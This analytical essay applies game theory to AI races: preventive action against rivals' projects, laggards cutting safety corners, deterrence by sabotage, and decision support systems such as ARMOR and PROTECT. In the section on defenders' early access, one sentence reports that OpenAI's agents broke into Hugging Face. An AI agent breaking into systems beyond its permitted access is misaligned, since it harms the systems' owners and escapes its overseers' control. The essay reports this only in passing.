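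People appear to make a matching assumption about language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Darija Barak and Miguel Costa-Gomes (2025) paid people to play the number game against other people and against language models. The subjects chose lower numbers against the models, mostly because more of them chose 0. This shift came mainly from the subjects who were best at strategic reasoning. Some who chose 0 said they expected the models to reason well, and others said they expected the models to cooperate.

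Overestimating a rival's reasoning can also lower a player's payoff in the release game. Suppose A and B have exchanged a dozen messages in the e-mail game, and B, like most people, considers this ample assurance and waits. If A follows the full argument and assumes that B does too, A releases and gets 3 instead of 4, while B gets 0. The number-game results, however, are only weak evidence about how the same models would act in a simulated crisis, because a number game has no history or escalation.

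### From students to governments

The subjects in most of these experiments were students who had a few minutes to decide. Governments and large firms have specialised staff, weeks or months to prepare, and written doctrine about how rivals behave, so one might expect them to reason further.

People seem to reason further when they have more time. In 1997 the economist Richard Thaler ran the number game as a contest in the *Financial Times*, and readers could think about it at home. Their average guess was about 19, roughly half that of Nagel's students, and the winning number was 13. The readers who entered were probably unusually interested in such puzzles, though, and even their average was well above 0. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta reported in 2016 that people also reason further when more is at stake and when they think their opponents are more sophisticated. An analyst therefore can't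 assume that a cabinet or a board will reason only as far as the subjects of one experiment did.

The evidence on seniority and staff is less encouraging. In the data that Camerer, Ho and Chong collected, a group of 20 chief executives averaged about 38 in a similar game, much like the students. In a 2005 experiment by Martin Kocher and Matthias Sutter, groups of three did no better than individuals in the first round but learned faster in later rounds. Developers and states get little such practice, because they make few major deployment decisions and may not find out for years why a rival acted as it did.

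Analysts in A's planning office might trace six steps of B's reasoning, but their work is useful only if B's leaders take those steps. If B's chief executive thinks only as far as "they will probably release, so we should too", an accurate forecast of B's decision follows the reasoning only to that point.

Doctrine can save an organisation from working out a rival's behaviour afresh under pressure, but it also works like the bottom assumption in a level-k model, because everyone in the organisation uses it as the rival's default behaviour. If the doctrine is that rivals always release, more staff and more time will produce longer arguments for the same conclusion. Joint release will then appear to confirm the doctrine, as it did B's opinion of A.

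Resources therefore offer better protection against shallow reasoning than against reasoning about the wrong game. The French army of 1940 got the game wrong despite having a general staff and months to prepare, and the US Air Force overestimated the Soviet missile force despite having professional analysts. Writers on strategy remember such cases because they were failures, so the cases cannot show how often organisations get the game wrong. But the American error ended when the United States found out how many missiles the Soviets had, not because anyone reasoned more deeply about Soviet intentions.

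## Windows of opportunity: acting on a temporary lead

In 1961 the United States discovered that it was well ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles, while the Soviet Union was working to catch up. A government or laboratory in that position has to decide whether to use its lead before it disappears.

A *window of opportunity* is a period in which a player is better off acting than waiting and choosing again later, because its advantage will shrink. A laboratory that expected to stay a year ahead forever would have no such window, since it could act just as effectively next year. The player must also be able to use its lead to gain something that outlasts the lead. Acting can mean releasing a system before testing is complete, using it in military operations or sabotaging a rival's project.

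A leader may want to *exploit* its lead, for example by signing long contracts with customers before its rival has a product to offer. It may want to *pre-empt* a move it thinks its rival is about to make. Or it may want to *prevent* a future shift in power, even if its rival has no plans to act now. These motives often occur together, but they have different remedies. Proof that the rival is not about to act would end the leader's reason to pre-empt, but not its reason to prevent, since the rival could be peaceful today and dominant in two years. To remove the motive for prevention, the rival would have to show that it won't use its later strength against the leader. Even with both reassurances, the leader would still exploit its lead as long as it gained enough by doing so.

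### Why a rising rival cannot promise restraint

Private information can keep two sides from agreeing on a division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes another obstacle, the *commitment problem*. The two sides can find a good agreement, but one will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can force it to comply.

Suppose A, the leader, and B, the rising rival, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and both value the two periods equally. In each period B proposes a division, and A either accepts it or acts. If A acts in the first period, the outcome decides who gets the prize in both periods. A has a 75 percent chance of winning, and the conflict destroys a fifth of the prize, so A expects 0.6 per period (0.75 × 0.8), or 1.2 in total. B expects 0.2 per period, or 0.4 in total.

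Both would do better under an agreement that gave A 0.65 and B 0.35 in each period. But B will be stronger in the second period, so A's *fallback*, the payoff it would expect from acting then, will be lower. B will then offer A only that much, and A will have no better option than accepting.

The most A can get from peace is therefore the whole prize now plus its fallback later. If the fallback is 0.3, B can keep the peace by offering 0.9 now and 0.3 later. A gets 1.2, as much as it would get by acting, and B gets 0.8, twice what it would get from a conflict. If the fallback is 0.1, A would get only 1.1 even if B offered the whole prize now, so A acts. In general, A acts if its fallback is below 0.2.

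Neither side has private information in this example, and B would promise A 0.2 in the second period to avoid a conflict. A acts anyway because B would have no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's account, a declining state that attacks for this reason fears the peace it would later have to accept, rather than an attack by its rival.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces such conflicts to large and rapid shifts in power. In the example, A acts if its position falls by more than 0.4. B must give A 0.6 in the first period to match what A could get by acting, which leaves B only 0.4 in that period to compensate A for the decline.

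How quickly A's lead fades matters. Suppose there are three periods, so that acting at the outset is worth 1.8 to A. If A's fallback drops to 0.2 a period right after the first period, peace gives A at most 1 now and 0.4 later, a total of 1.4, so A acts. If the fallback is 0.5 a period in the second period and drops to 0.2 only in the third, A could still get 1 by acting in the second period, so B would have to offer A that much over the last two periods. Peace is then worth up to 2 to A, which is enough to prevent a conflict.

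Powell finds the same mechanism behind pre-emption. If striking first gives an advantage, a player that holds back lets that advantage pass to its rival. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that this is equivalent to a large, very rapid shift in power.

The mechanism also affects bargaining over sources of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. Advanced chips are similar, since a country that sells them to a rival as part of a deal strengthens that rival in the next negotiation.

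Better information does not solve a commitment problem and can even make a conflict start sooner. In Powell's reading of the 1930s, Britain and France made a series of concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. Britain went to war after it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that existing versions of the theory explain how a conflict solves the commitment problem only if it destroys one side. In the example, A's action settles the matter permanently. If sabotage only delayed B's project by a year, A would then have to decide whether to attack again. Powell describes a separate reason for war, which is that arming indefinitely to deter a rival may cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

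### Acting on an estimate

So far, A has known how strong B will become. Suppose instead that B has a project that succeeds with probability q. Success would reduce A's fallback to 0, while failure would leave it at 0.6. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.6(1 − q) to A. If A thinks q is above 2/3, this is less than 1.2, so A acts.

Overestimating q can lead to a needless attack. If q is really 0.5, B can keep the peace by offering 0.9 now, since A can expect another 0.3 on average later. But if A's analysts put q at 0.8, A thinks peace is worth at most 1.12, so it attacks.

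The attack destroys 0.4 of a total prize of 2, and B bears the whole loss. A gets 1.2 either way, because B makes the offers and would have kept the 0.4 saved by avoiding an attack. A therefore has little incentive to check its estimate. B has a strong incentive to correct that estimate, but B would claim that its project was failing even if it were going well, so A will discount what B says.

B's behaviour depends on what it thinks A's estimate is. Suppose striking first would raise B's conflict payoff from 0.4 to 0.6. If B thinks A will attack with probability r, waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.4r to B, so B strikes first if r is above 1/2. But A's actual estimate of q might be only 0.5, in which case A would have accepted B's offer. B then attacks because it is wrong about A's estimate, even if A is right about the project. If A discovers what B believes, A has a reason to strike before B does.

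B could avoid this danger by proving that it had stopped the project. A's fallback would then stay at 0.6, and B would get 0.8 over the two periods. B would get no more by continuing openly, since it would have to compensate A in advance for the expected loss. B would be more tempted to continue in secret, because if A suspected nothing, A would accept 0.6 in the first period and B would expect 1.1 in total with q at 0.5.

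### Secret projects and mistaken attacks

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investments, which a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see these investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making them, and peace prevails. If investments can stay hidden, a state may try to complete one before its rival can respond. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that an investment is under way.

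Their formulas also apply to a variant of the example in which A makes the offers. Under the current balance of power, A gives B 0.2 a period and keeps 0.8. B can spend 0.1 on a secret project that would force A to give it 0.7 in the second period. If A strikes in the first period, it gets 0.6 instead of 0.8 in that period, but it stops any project. A therefore gives up 0.2 to avoid a possible loss of 0.5, and it strikes if it thinks the chance of a project is above 40 percent.

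Before deciding whether to strike, A has some chance of detecting a project if there is one. A always strikes if it detects one, and may strike even if it finds nothing.

| Chance of detecting a project | B starts a project | A strikes | Share of strikes made when there is no project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 50% | 57% | 71% | 36% |
| 70% | 69% | 66% | 16% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

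As the chance of detection rises from 0 to 70 percent, A strikes slightly less often and makes far fewer mistakes, but B starts more projects because A becomes less willing to strike without evidence. At 80 percent, a project is no longer worthwhile for B even if A strikes only on evidence, so both projects and strikes stop. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs, and real behaviour would probably change less abruptly. But a government that has improved its intelligence and seen little benefit may be close to the point where further improvement would help a great deal.

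B makes only one decision in this model, whereas real projects take years and can stall. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme over time with imperfect information. Without a nonproliferation agreement, the watching state waits until its rival seems about to succeed and then attacks. By waiting, it may avoid a war, because the programme could fail by itself. But chance affects both when the programme makes progress and when the watching state notices, so their model produces surprise successes, crises over suspected progress and possibly "mistaken" wars. Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of the historical interactions they examined.

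They warn against assuming that every measure against a rival's project makes the project less likely. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises their conclusion that sabotage, better intelligence and the ability to attack preventively can have unintended effects. A policy that discourages one state from seeking nuclear weapons may encourage another to seek them.

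Waiting until success seems imminent is also riskier with AI than with nuclear weapons if the last stage is very fast. A state that watches a rival's AI improve slowly for years might have only weeks to respond once AI systems start to accelerate AI research. It would have to decide earlier, on weaker evidence.

### When a laggard gambles

A laggard may also see a window of opportunity, because it can still overtake the leader now but expects to lose that chance later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is closer to the leader, the laggard cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that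 case, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up.

Both enmity and capability affect whether a laggard gambles on an untested system. As in the race models, a player gets 1 for winning, 1 − e if its rival wins and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. Suppose a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys an untested system, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing anyway. Waiting is worth 1 − e and gambling is worth 0.3 + 0.6(1 − e), so it gambles if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 2 percent, with the same risk of disaster, it would gamble only if e were above 0.83.

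Now suppose the laggard catches up and has an even chance of winning safely if both sides wait. Waiting is then worth 1 − e/2. If the odds of the gamble are unchanged and a failed attempt leaves the players level, the laggard gambles only if e is above 0.5. At an enmity of 0.4, it would gamble while behind but wait once it had caught up.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making the riskiest technologies safer can have little benefit, or even increase the danger, if states are not yet deploying them. With an enmity of 0.4 and a 30 percent chance of winning, the laggard in the example will not gamble if the risk of disaster is 25 percent. If safety research reduces the risk to 15 percent, the laggard gambles, so the actual risk rises from zero to 15 percent. Further research could still make everyone safer by making the risk very small.

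*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about close rivals. In its model, two states each either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The outcome depends on the capability gap between the states and the perceived harm of losing control of the technology. If that harm is high enough, both states pause. Under some conditions, either joint pausing or joint racing is stable, as in the release game. If the states are nearly level and the perceived harm is low enough, both race because each fears being overtaken, a situation called "preemption". In the last situation, "subversion", the laggard races while the leader, which expects to win safely, pauses.

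To see how subversion arises, suppose that winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. As in the paper, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, though here the risk applies only if the racing state wins. The leader wins if both states make the same choice, but a laggard that races against a paused leader overtakes it with probability p. If the laggard also pauses, it gets 0, so it races when 0.85 − 0.15C is positive, or when C is below about 5.7. The size of p does not affect this choice because the laggard has no chance of winning if it pauses.

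The leader's reply depends heavily on that chance, p. If p is 20 percent, the leader prefers to pause against a racing laggard when C is above about 0.4. If p is 50 percent, C has to be above about 4.7. Subversion is therefore possible over a wide range of values for C when the gap between the states is large, and over a narrow range when they are close.

The two papers reach different conclusions about close races partly because they model waiting differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that waits can learn to deploy more safely and may still win. In the other model, each state chooses only once, so a state that waits while an equal rival races is likely to lose. A close race is therefore less dangerous if a state that falls slightly behind still has time to recover.

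The 15 percent risk is also weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys about the overall dangers of advanced AI, which did not ask about the extra risk a state takes by racing. Their model lets states only pause completely or race at that fixed risk, while a real government could choose something in between. The model is more useful for showing how incentives change than for predicting which situation the United States and China are in.

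### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. A state that made a bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, attacks on its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

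The analogy to nuclear deterrence is limited because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss, while a state relying on sabotage must act before its rival succeeds. It must therefore detect the project in time and be able to stop it. Debs and Monteiro's work suggests that such a threat could keep the peace if projects were visible enough. When detection is weaker, the same threat leads to attacks on projects that do not exist.

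AI projects are hard to observe in the necessary detail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Satellites may reveal a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is serving customers or training a system for military use. The threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to disperse and hide its projects, which would make them even harder to detect.

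Even if each side could observe the other perfectly, it would still have to decide which activities should trigger an attack. A threshold set at large training runs would cover much ordinary commercial research, while one set at AI systems that rapidly improve their successors might leave too little time to respond. If the two sides have different thresholds in mind, one may cross the other's without knowing it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted the aim of deterrence but looked for changes the proposal would need in order to work.

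The threat must also be believable despite the risk of escalation. In the two-period example, A gains at least 0.2 by acting if its later fallback would be 0. Suppose acting carried a small chance of a nuclear war that would reduce A's payoff by 20, ten times the value of the whole prize. A 1 percent chance would cancel the gain of 0.2, so B could reasonably doubt a threat that carried a higher risk. Covert sabotage might carry less risk, but Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough.

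They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite two sceptical replies to this kind of scheme: Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attacks, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. The threat could therefore be least believable early on, when sabotage would be safest, and most believable when little time remained to negotiate.

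### How decisive a lead would be

The case for preventive action assumes that the winner of an AI race could dominate the loser. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. This differs from the decisiveness of a race, which is how much a small lead affects who wins. The paper considers preventive war especially plausible if states believe that AI would provide a decisive strategic advantage and a rival cannot commit not to use it. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also treats the commitment problem as the more serious of Fearon's two causes of war. It calls the likely result a pre-emptive war, although a war fought before a rival has a superintelligence would usually be called preventive.

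In the two-period example, doubt that success would be decisive has the same effect as doubt that the project will succeed. Suppose a successful project gives B a decisive advantage with probability d and otherwise leaves A's fallback at 0.6. A then acts only if q × d is above 2/3. Even if A is 90 percent sure that the project will succeed, it should hold back unless it thinks success has at least a 74 percent chance of being decisive.

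There are several reasons to doubt that it would be. Rendall and colleagues report the view that spies could quickly copy a leader's advances. They also cite sceptics who argue that new ideas take time to pass through procurement and production. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, but Fearon argues in a 2025 essay, *One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution*, that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even by a superintelligence. If he is right, a country that loses the race but keeps its nuclear deterrent has a later fallback well above 0.

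Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quicker to use force in a crisis. For now, however, policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. In the example's terms, they have a low estimate of q or d, which protects against preventive war. The same complacency may lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

Current leads appear to be short, though the evidence is thin. Amodei estimates that US models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that leads between US companies are rarely more than a few months. But he heads one of those companies and wants to preserve the American lead. Hidden internal models could also make the true leads longer.

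A lead's strategic value depends on what the leader can do before its rival catches up. If capability doubled every four months, a six-month lead would make the leader's systems about 2.8 times as capable by that measure. If it doubled every month, the same lead would make them 64 times as capable. Even then, the leader would have to turn better software into something lasting, such as military equipment or control of essential infrastructure, before the lead ended. A short lead is therefore poor evidence of a decisive advantage under current conditions, but its shortness would be less reassuring if progress accelerated sharply.

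Governments do not always act on a lead that is about to end. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. This is a single case, and the Soviet conventional army in Europe would have inflicted heavy losses if the United States had attacked. But the case suggests that a government can recognize a temporary advantage and still decide against using force because the losses would be too great or because it would be wrong.

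### A window for defenders

Developers can also use a temporary lead to reduce danger, as Anthropic did when it gave Mozilla and other defenders early access to its Mythos model.

Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that at least one defender used the opportunity well. The number of repairs does not measure the attacks prevented, since attackers might never have found some of the flaws. A repair also protects only users who install it. Large organisations with skilled security teams can make better use of a few months of access than hospitals or small firms, even though the public release exposes all of them to stronger attackers.

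The length of the window depends on competitors as well as the developer. Suppose defenders repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. After four months of exclusive access, they will have repaired 59 percent. If a competitor releases an equally capable model to everyone after two months, defenders will have repaired only 36 percent when attackers gain the same tools. Since leading US companies are often only a few months apart, a long period of exclusive access may require an agreement among them. Without one, a developer that expects a competitor to release soon has less reason to give up sales by waiting.

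Limits on customers also do not control what happens inside the developer. No rule about which customers could use a model would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

Early access to an AI system can look threatening to another state even when it is meant for defence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can be used both to improve cybersecurity and to undermine it, and a system that finds flaws in a defender's software can also help find flaws in a rival's. If an American company gives early access only to American agencies and firms, China may not be able to tell whether they are repairing their own systems or preparing to attack Chinese ones. China could then see the period before public release as a window for the United States to attack, and try to act first. Giving some foreign defenders access, or sharing repairs for software that both countries use, would reduce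 this fear but would also give up part of the American lead.

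## From model to advice: what a decision support system computes

To act on these models, a government or laboratory would have to turn them into a recommendation. A *decision support system* is software that models a choice and advises the person making it. US security agencies began using game-theoretic systems of this kind in 2007. The work is divided between analyst and software roughly as follows.

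| Step | What the analyst supplies | What the machine computes |
|---|---|---|
| List | The players, their actions and the types each rival might be | Every combination of actions and types |
| Elicit | Payoffs and probabilities, from experts or data | Further payoffs that follow from those answers |
| Solve | The standard for a good choice, such as an equilibrium or the best worst case | The action, or random mixture of actions, that meets the standard |
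| Vary | The range within which each input might lie | The points at which the recommendation changes |
| Report | The decision about what to show | Tables and maps |

A mistake in the first row carries through to the last. If the analyst leaves out an action, as players in a hypergame may do, no later calculation will reveal the omission.

The analyst also decides whether to treat the rival as a player. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article for the Australian Army, warns that most AI systems treat anything they did not cause as chance. A machine that treats an adversary's moves this way will not detect that the adversary has changed its plan. The article calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. It recommends that machines also estimate what adversaries estimate about others, while humans remain in command.

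### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The police at Los Angeles International Airport used to alternate their road checkpoints daily, a pattern that a patient attacker could learn. In August 2007 they began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) to choose checkpoints at random, and in November they extended its use to dog patrols in the terminals.

ARMOR treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, uses a small example to show why commitment can help. The leader's payoff is listed first.

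| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both choose at once, the leader plays top, the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to a coin toss between top and bottom, the follower knows the odds but not the result, so it plays right and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The follower does better playing right as long as the leader plays top less than two thirds of the time, so the best commitment gives the leader just under 3.67 on average.

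The airport police move first by committing to a random mixture of checkpoints. The game is *Bayesian* because the police do not know which type of attacker they face. A well-financed group and an amateur would each study the mixture, then choose the road that suited them best or decide not to attack.

The analyst supplies the probability of each type, the damage an attack by each road would cause, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which is lower when traffic is heavy. The analyst enters the attacker's payoffs separately, because even a captured attacker might value the publicity.

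The solver, called DOBSS, finds the mixture that gives the police the highest expected payoff when each type attacks the road that is best for it. The police's payoff depends on checkpoint probabilities, which can take any value from 0 to 1, multiplied by variables that are 1 if a type attacks a given road and 0 if it doesn't. These products make the problem hard to solve directly, so DOBSS replaces each one with a single new variable. Standard software for *mixed-integer linear programs* can then find the best mixture.

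DOBSS also keeps the attacker types separate. With four types that have eight options each, Harsanyi's method would merge them into a single opponent with 4,096 (8⁴) possible plans, while DOBSS handles only 32 (4 × 8) options. DOBSS found the best mixture within 80 seconds in the dog patrol problem, which had four attacker types and 784 possible assignments for the police. An older exact method could handle only two types within a 20-minute limit.

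The software then draws a schedule from the mixture. Suppose the police can put checkpoints on two of three roads, and road 3 leads to little of value. The best mixture might give a 70 percent chance to the pair of roads 1 and 2, and a 15 percent chance to each of the other two pairs.

Officers can force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots, for example because they have intelligence about a particular road. If they forbid road 3, ARMOR always picks roads 1 and 2, and the schedule becomes predictable again. ARMOR warns officers who force a very unlikely combination or forbid a very likely one, but it leaves their instruction in place. In *Security Applications* (2009), Pita, Bellamane and colleagues reported that officers rarely used these overrides, although having them helped the police accept the system.

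Evaluations of ARMOR differ greatly in what they can show. In one, the designers compared its schedules with schedules that gave every option the same probability. On a Friday in the test data, three dog teams scored 1.37 with ARMOR, while six teams assigned with equal probabilities scored −1.47. But the designers used the same payoffs to build the schedules and to score them, so ARMOR was almost certain to score higher. The comparison measures how much the weighting helps if the payoffs are right, without testing whether they are.

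In a more informative sensitivity test with two attacker types, the recommended mixture barely changed as the probability of one type varied from 10 to 90 percent. The police could therefore use the advice without a good estimate of that probability.

There is little field evidence of ARMOR's effect on security. Officers made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport, but nobody knows how many they would have made under the old system. The 2009 article explains why better evidence is hard to get. Agencies do not want to publish their weaknesses, and deliberately giving travellers worse protection on some days would be unethical. The number of planned attacks also changes for reasons unrelated to the schedule.

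### Patrols for an attacker who makes mistakes

ARMOR assumes that every attacker always finds its best option. The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system, used in the port of Boston from April 2011, drops this assumption. It produces a list of patrols, each with a starting time, the sites to visit and what the crew should do at each.

PROTECT uses a *quantal response* model, in which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(θU), where U is its payoff to the person choosing and θ measures how reliably that person picks the best option. At θ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as θ grows the person comes closer to always picking the best.

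In the small Stackelberg example, the follower is indifferent between left and right when the leader plays top two thirds of the time. If the follower then chose left half the time, the leader's payoff would fall from 3.67 to 2.67. If θ is 2, the leader does best by playing top only 28 percent of the time. Right is then clearly better for the follower, and the leader's payoff is 3.10. This safer mixture still gives the leader 3.28 if the follower turns out to be perfectly rational.

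*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in simulations, this approach performed significantly better under real-world uncertainties than one that assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The study also compared PROTECT's schedules with human-made ones, and a team of mock attackers assessed the patrols before and after the Coast Guard adopted PROTECT. Mock attackers provide a more independent test than ARMOR's scores because they can judge patrols without using the model's payoffs, though they may not think like real attackers. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) reports that the Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success and began testing PROTECT in New York.

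### Why guards are easier to advise than laboratories

The police publish nothing about their schedule, but they repeat it daily, and terrorist groups often watch a target for a long time before attacking. The attacker can therefore learn the odds by watching and does not have to guess what the police expect it to do, which removes most of the problem of beliefs about beliefs. But a laboratory releases too few models for a rival to learn by watching that it waits, say, a third of the time.

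Unpredictability helps a guard because the guard and the attacker have opposing interests. In the release game, however, both developers gain if each can predict that the other will wait. A developer that randomised would give its rival a reason to release.

The police also have no hidden type in ARMOR, so only the attacker has a secret. Li and colleagues note that solvers can avoid the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs in such cases, because a player that sees everything the other sees can also work out what the other believes. This does not apply to two laboratories or two states that keep secrets from each other.

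Terrorist attacks and disastrous AI releases are both rare, so systems that advise guards or laboratories get little feedback on whether the payoffs they assumed were right.

### A report for the release game

Suppose A's analysts think B will wait with probability 0.6. With the payoffs in the original table, waiting is again worth 2.4 and releasing 2.6, so the software recommends releasing.

The system can also compute how much A would gain from knowing B's choice in advance. With that information, A would wait when B waited and release when B released, for an average payoff of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. That is 0.6 more than A can get without the information, so A should be willing to give up as much as 0.6 to obtain it.

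Less reliable intelligence is worth less. A source that is right 80 percent of the time, whichever choice B makes, raises A's payoff to 2.92, a gain of 0.32. Below an accuracy of about 57 percent, the source is worth nothing because A would release regardless of the report.

These figures assume that B behaves as it would if it were unobserved. If B knows that A will see B's choice before choosing, B is the leader in a Stackelberg game, and treating its choice as a fixed 60 percent chance is the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. An ordinary B can then count on an ordinary A to match its choice. B gets 4 if both wait and 2 if both release, so it waits.

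How much A gains from this depends on why B might have released. If all of the 40 percent came from ordinary developers that did not trust A, they will now wait. A then gets 4, and openly watching B is worth 1.4. If it all came from committed releasers, they will release anyway, and the value of watching stays at 0.6.

A committed releaser that knows it is being watched may also fake signs of delay. If A sees the same signs from every type and realises they are uninformative, the intelligence is worthless. If A believes them, it always waits and gets 2.4, which is 0.2 less than it would get with no intelligence. The value of the same source can therefore range from −0.2 to 1.4, and an analyst who reports only 0.6 has assumed that the surveillance is secret and accurate.

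### A map of two beliefs

The figure of 0.6 also combines doubt about whether B is a committed releaser with doubt about whether an ordinary B would trust A enough to wait. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is committed, and that an ordinary B would wait 75 percent of the time. B then waits with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The result is also 0.6 if A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is committed, and that an ordinary B would certainly wait.

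The software recommends releasing in both cases, but A's options for changing the situation differ. In the first case, reassuring B might help. If an ordinary B became 85 percent likely to wait, the overall chance that B waits would rise to 0.68, and A should wait. In the second case, reassurance is useless because every ordinary B is already waiting. Only evidence about B's type could change A's decision.

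A better report would therefore use two numbers, the chance A gives to B being committed and the chance B gives to A being committed. If both developers know both numbers, and leaving aside equilibria in which they randomise, the advice to an ordinary A looks like this:

| | B thinks A is 20% likely to be committed | B thinks A is 40% likely to be committed |
|---|---|---|
| **A thinks B is 20% likely to be committed** | Two equilibria: ordinary developers wait (worth 3.2 to A) or everyone releases (worth 2) | Release |
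| **A thinks B is 40% likely to be committed** | Release | Release |

The boundary is at one third for each belief, the same as the earlier threshold for waiting. On a map with both beliefs running from 0 to 100 percent, waiting is possible only in one corner, which covers a ninth of the area.

A can also use the map to decide what to work on. If A trusts B but B distrusts A, A should give B evidence about A, for instance by admitting evaluators. If B trusts A but A distrusts B, A should look for evidence about B. If they distrust each other, neither step is enough alone.

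In the corner with two equilibria, a system that prints only one action has chosen an equilibrium for its user. Many solvers stop at the first equilibrium they find, so the programmer's choice of starting point could determine whether A releases. If both developers used the same software, its default setting might even bring about the outcome it predicted.

The report should instead give both equilibria, with their payoffs, and the belief that would justify waiting. If A thinks B is 20 percent likely to be committed, A should wait only if it thinks an ordinary B is at least 83 percent likely to wait. A would have to judge how likely an ordinary B is to wait from past behaviour, communication between the two developers and anything else that makes waiting the expected choice, because this likelihood can't be calculated from the payoffs.

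### When the inputs are doubtful

The simplest way to deal with doubtful inputs is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing one input at a time to see when the advice changes. The results for the report that recommended releasing at 0.6 are as follows.

| Input | Value in the report | Waiting becomes better when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B waits | 0.6 | above 0.67 |
| Payoff from waiting together | 4 | above 4.33 |
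| Payoff from waiting alone | 0 | above 0.5 |
| Payoff from releasing alone | 3 | below 2.67 |
| Payoff from releasing together | 2 | below 1.5 |

Each of these changes is small enough that reasonable experts could disagree about it, so the recommendation to release is fragile. A reader could not tell this from the figures 2.6 and 2.4. Several inputs may also be slightly wrong at once, and changing them one by one would miss this.

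Another approach is to give a range for the uncertain probability and choose the action with the best worst-case expected payoff. Suppose the analysts' best estimate is that B will wait with probability 0.75, but they consider anything from 0.6 to 0.9 plausible. At 0.75, A should wait, because its expected payoff is 3 from waiting and 2.75 from releasing. At 0.6, the worst case, A should release.

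*Minimax regret* compares each action with the one A would have chosen had it known the truth. In the release game, the regret is 1 for releasing when B waits and 2 for waiting when B releases. If the probability that B waits is between 0.6 and 0.9, the expected regret is at most 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 from waiting and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from releasing. Minimax regret therefore favours waiting if A has to pick one action outright, although worst-case payoff favours releasing.

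A can reduce its worst regret further by randomising. If it waits one time in three, its expected payoff is two thirds of a point below what it could have got by knowing B's choice. This holds whatever B does, so A does not need to estimate how likely B is to make each choice. However, a board might reasonably refuse to decide a release by rolling a die, and, as before, an unpredictable A would be harder for B to trust.

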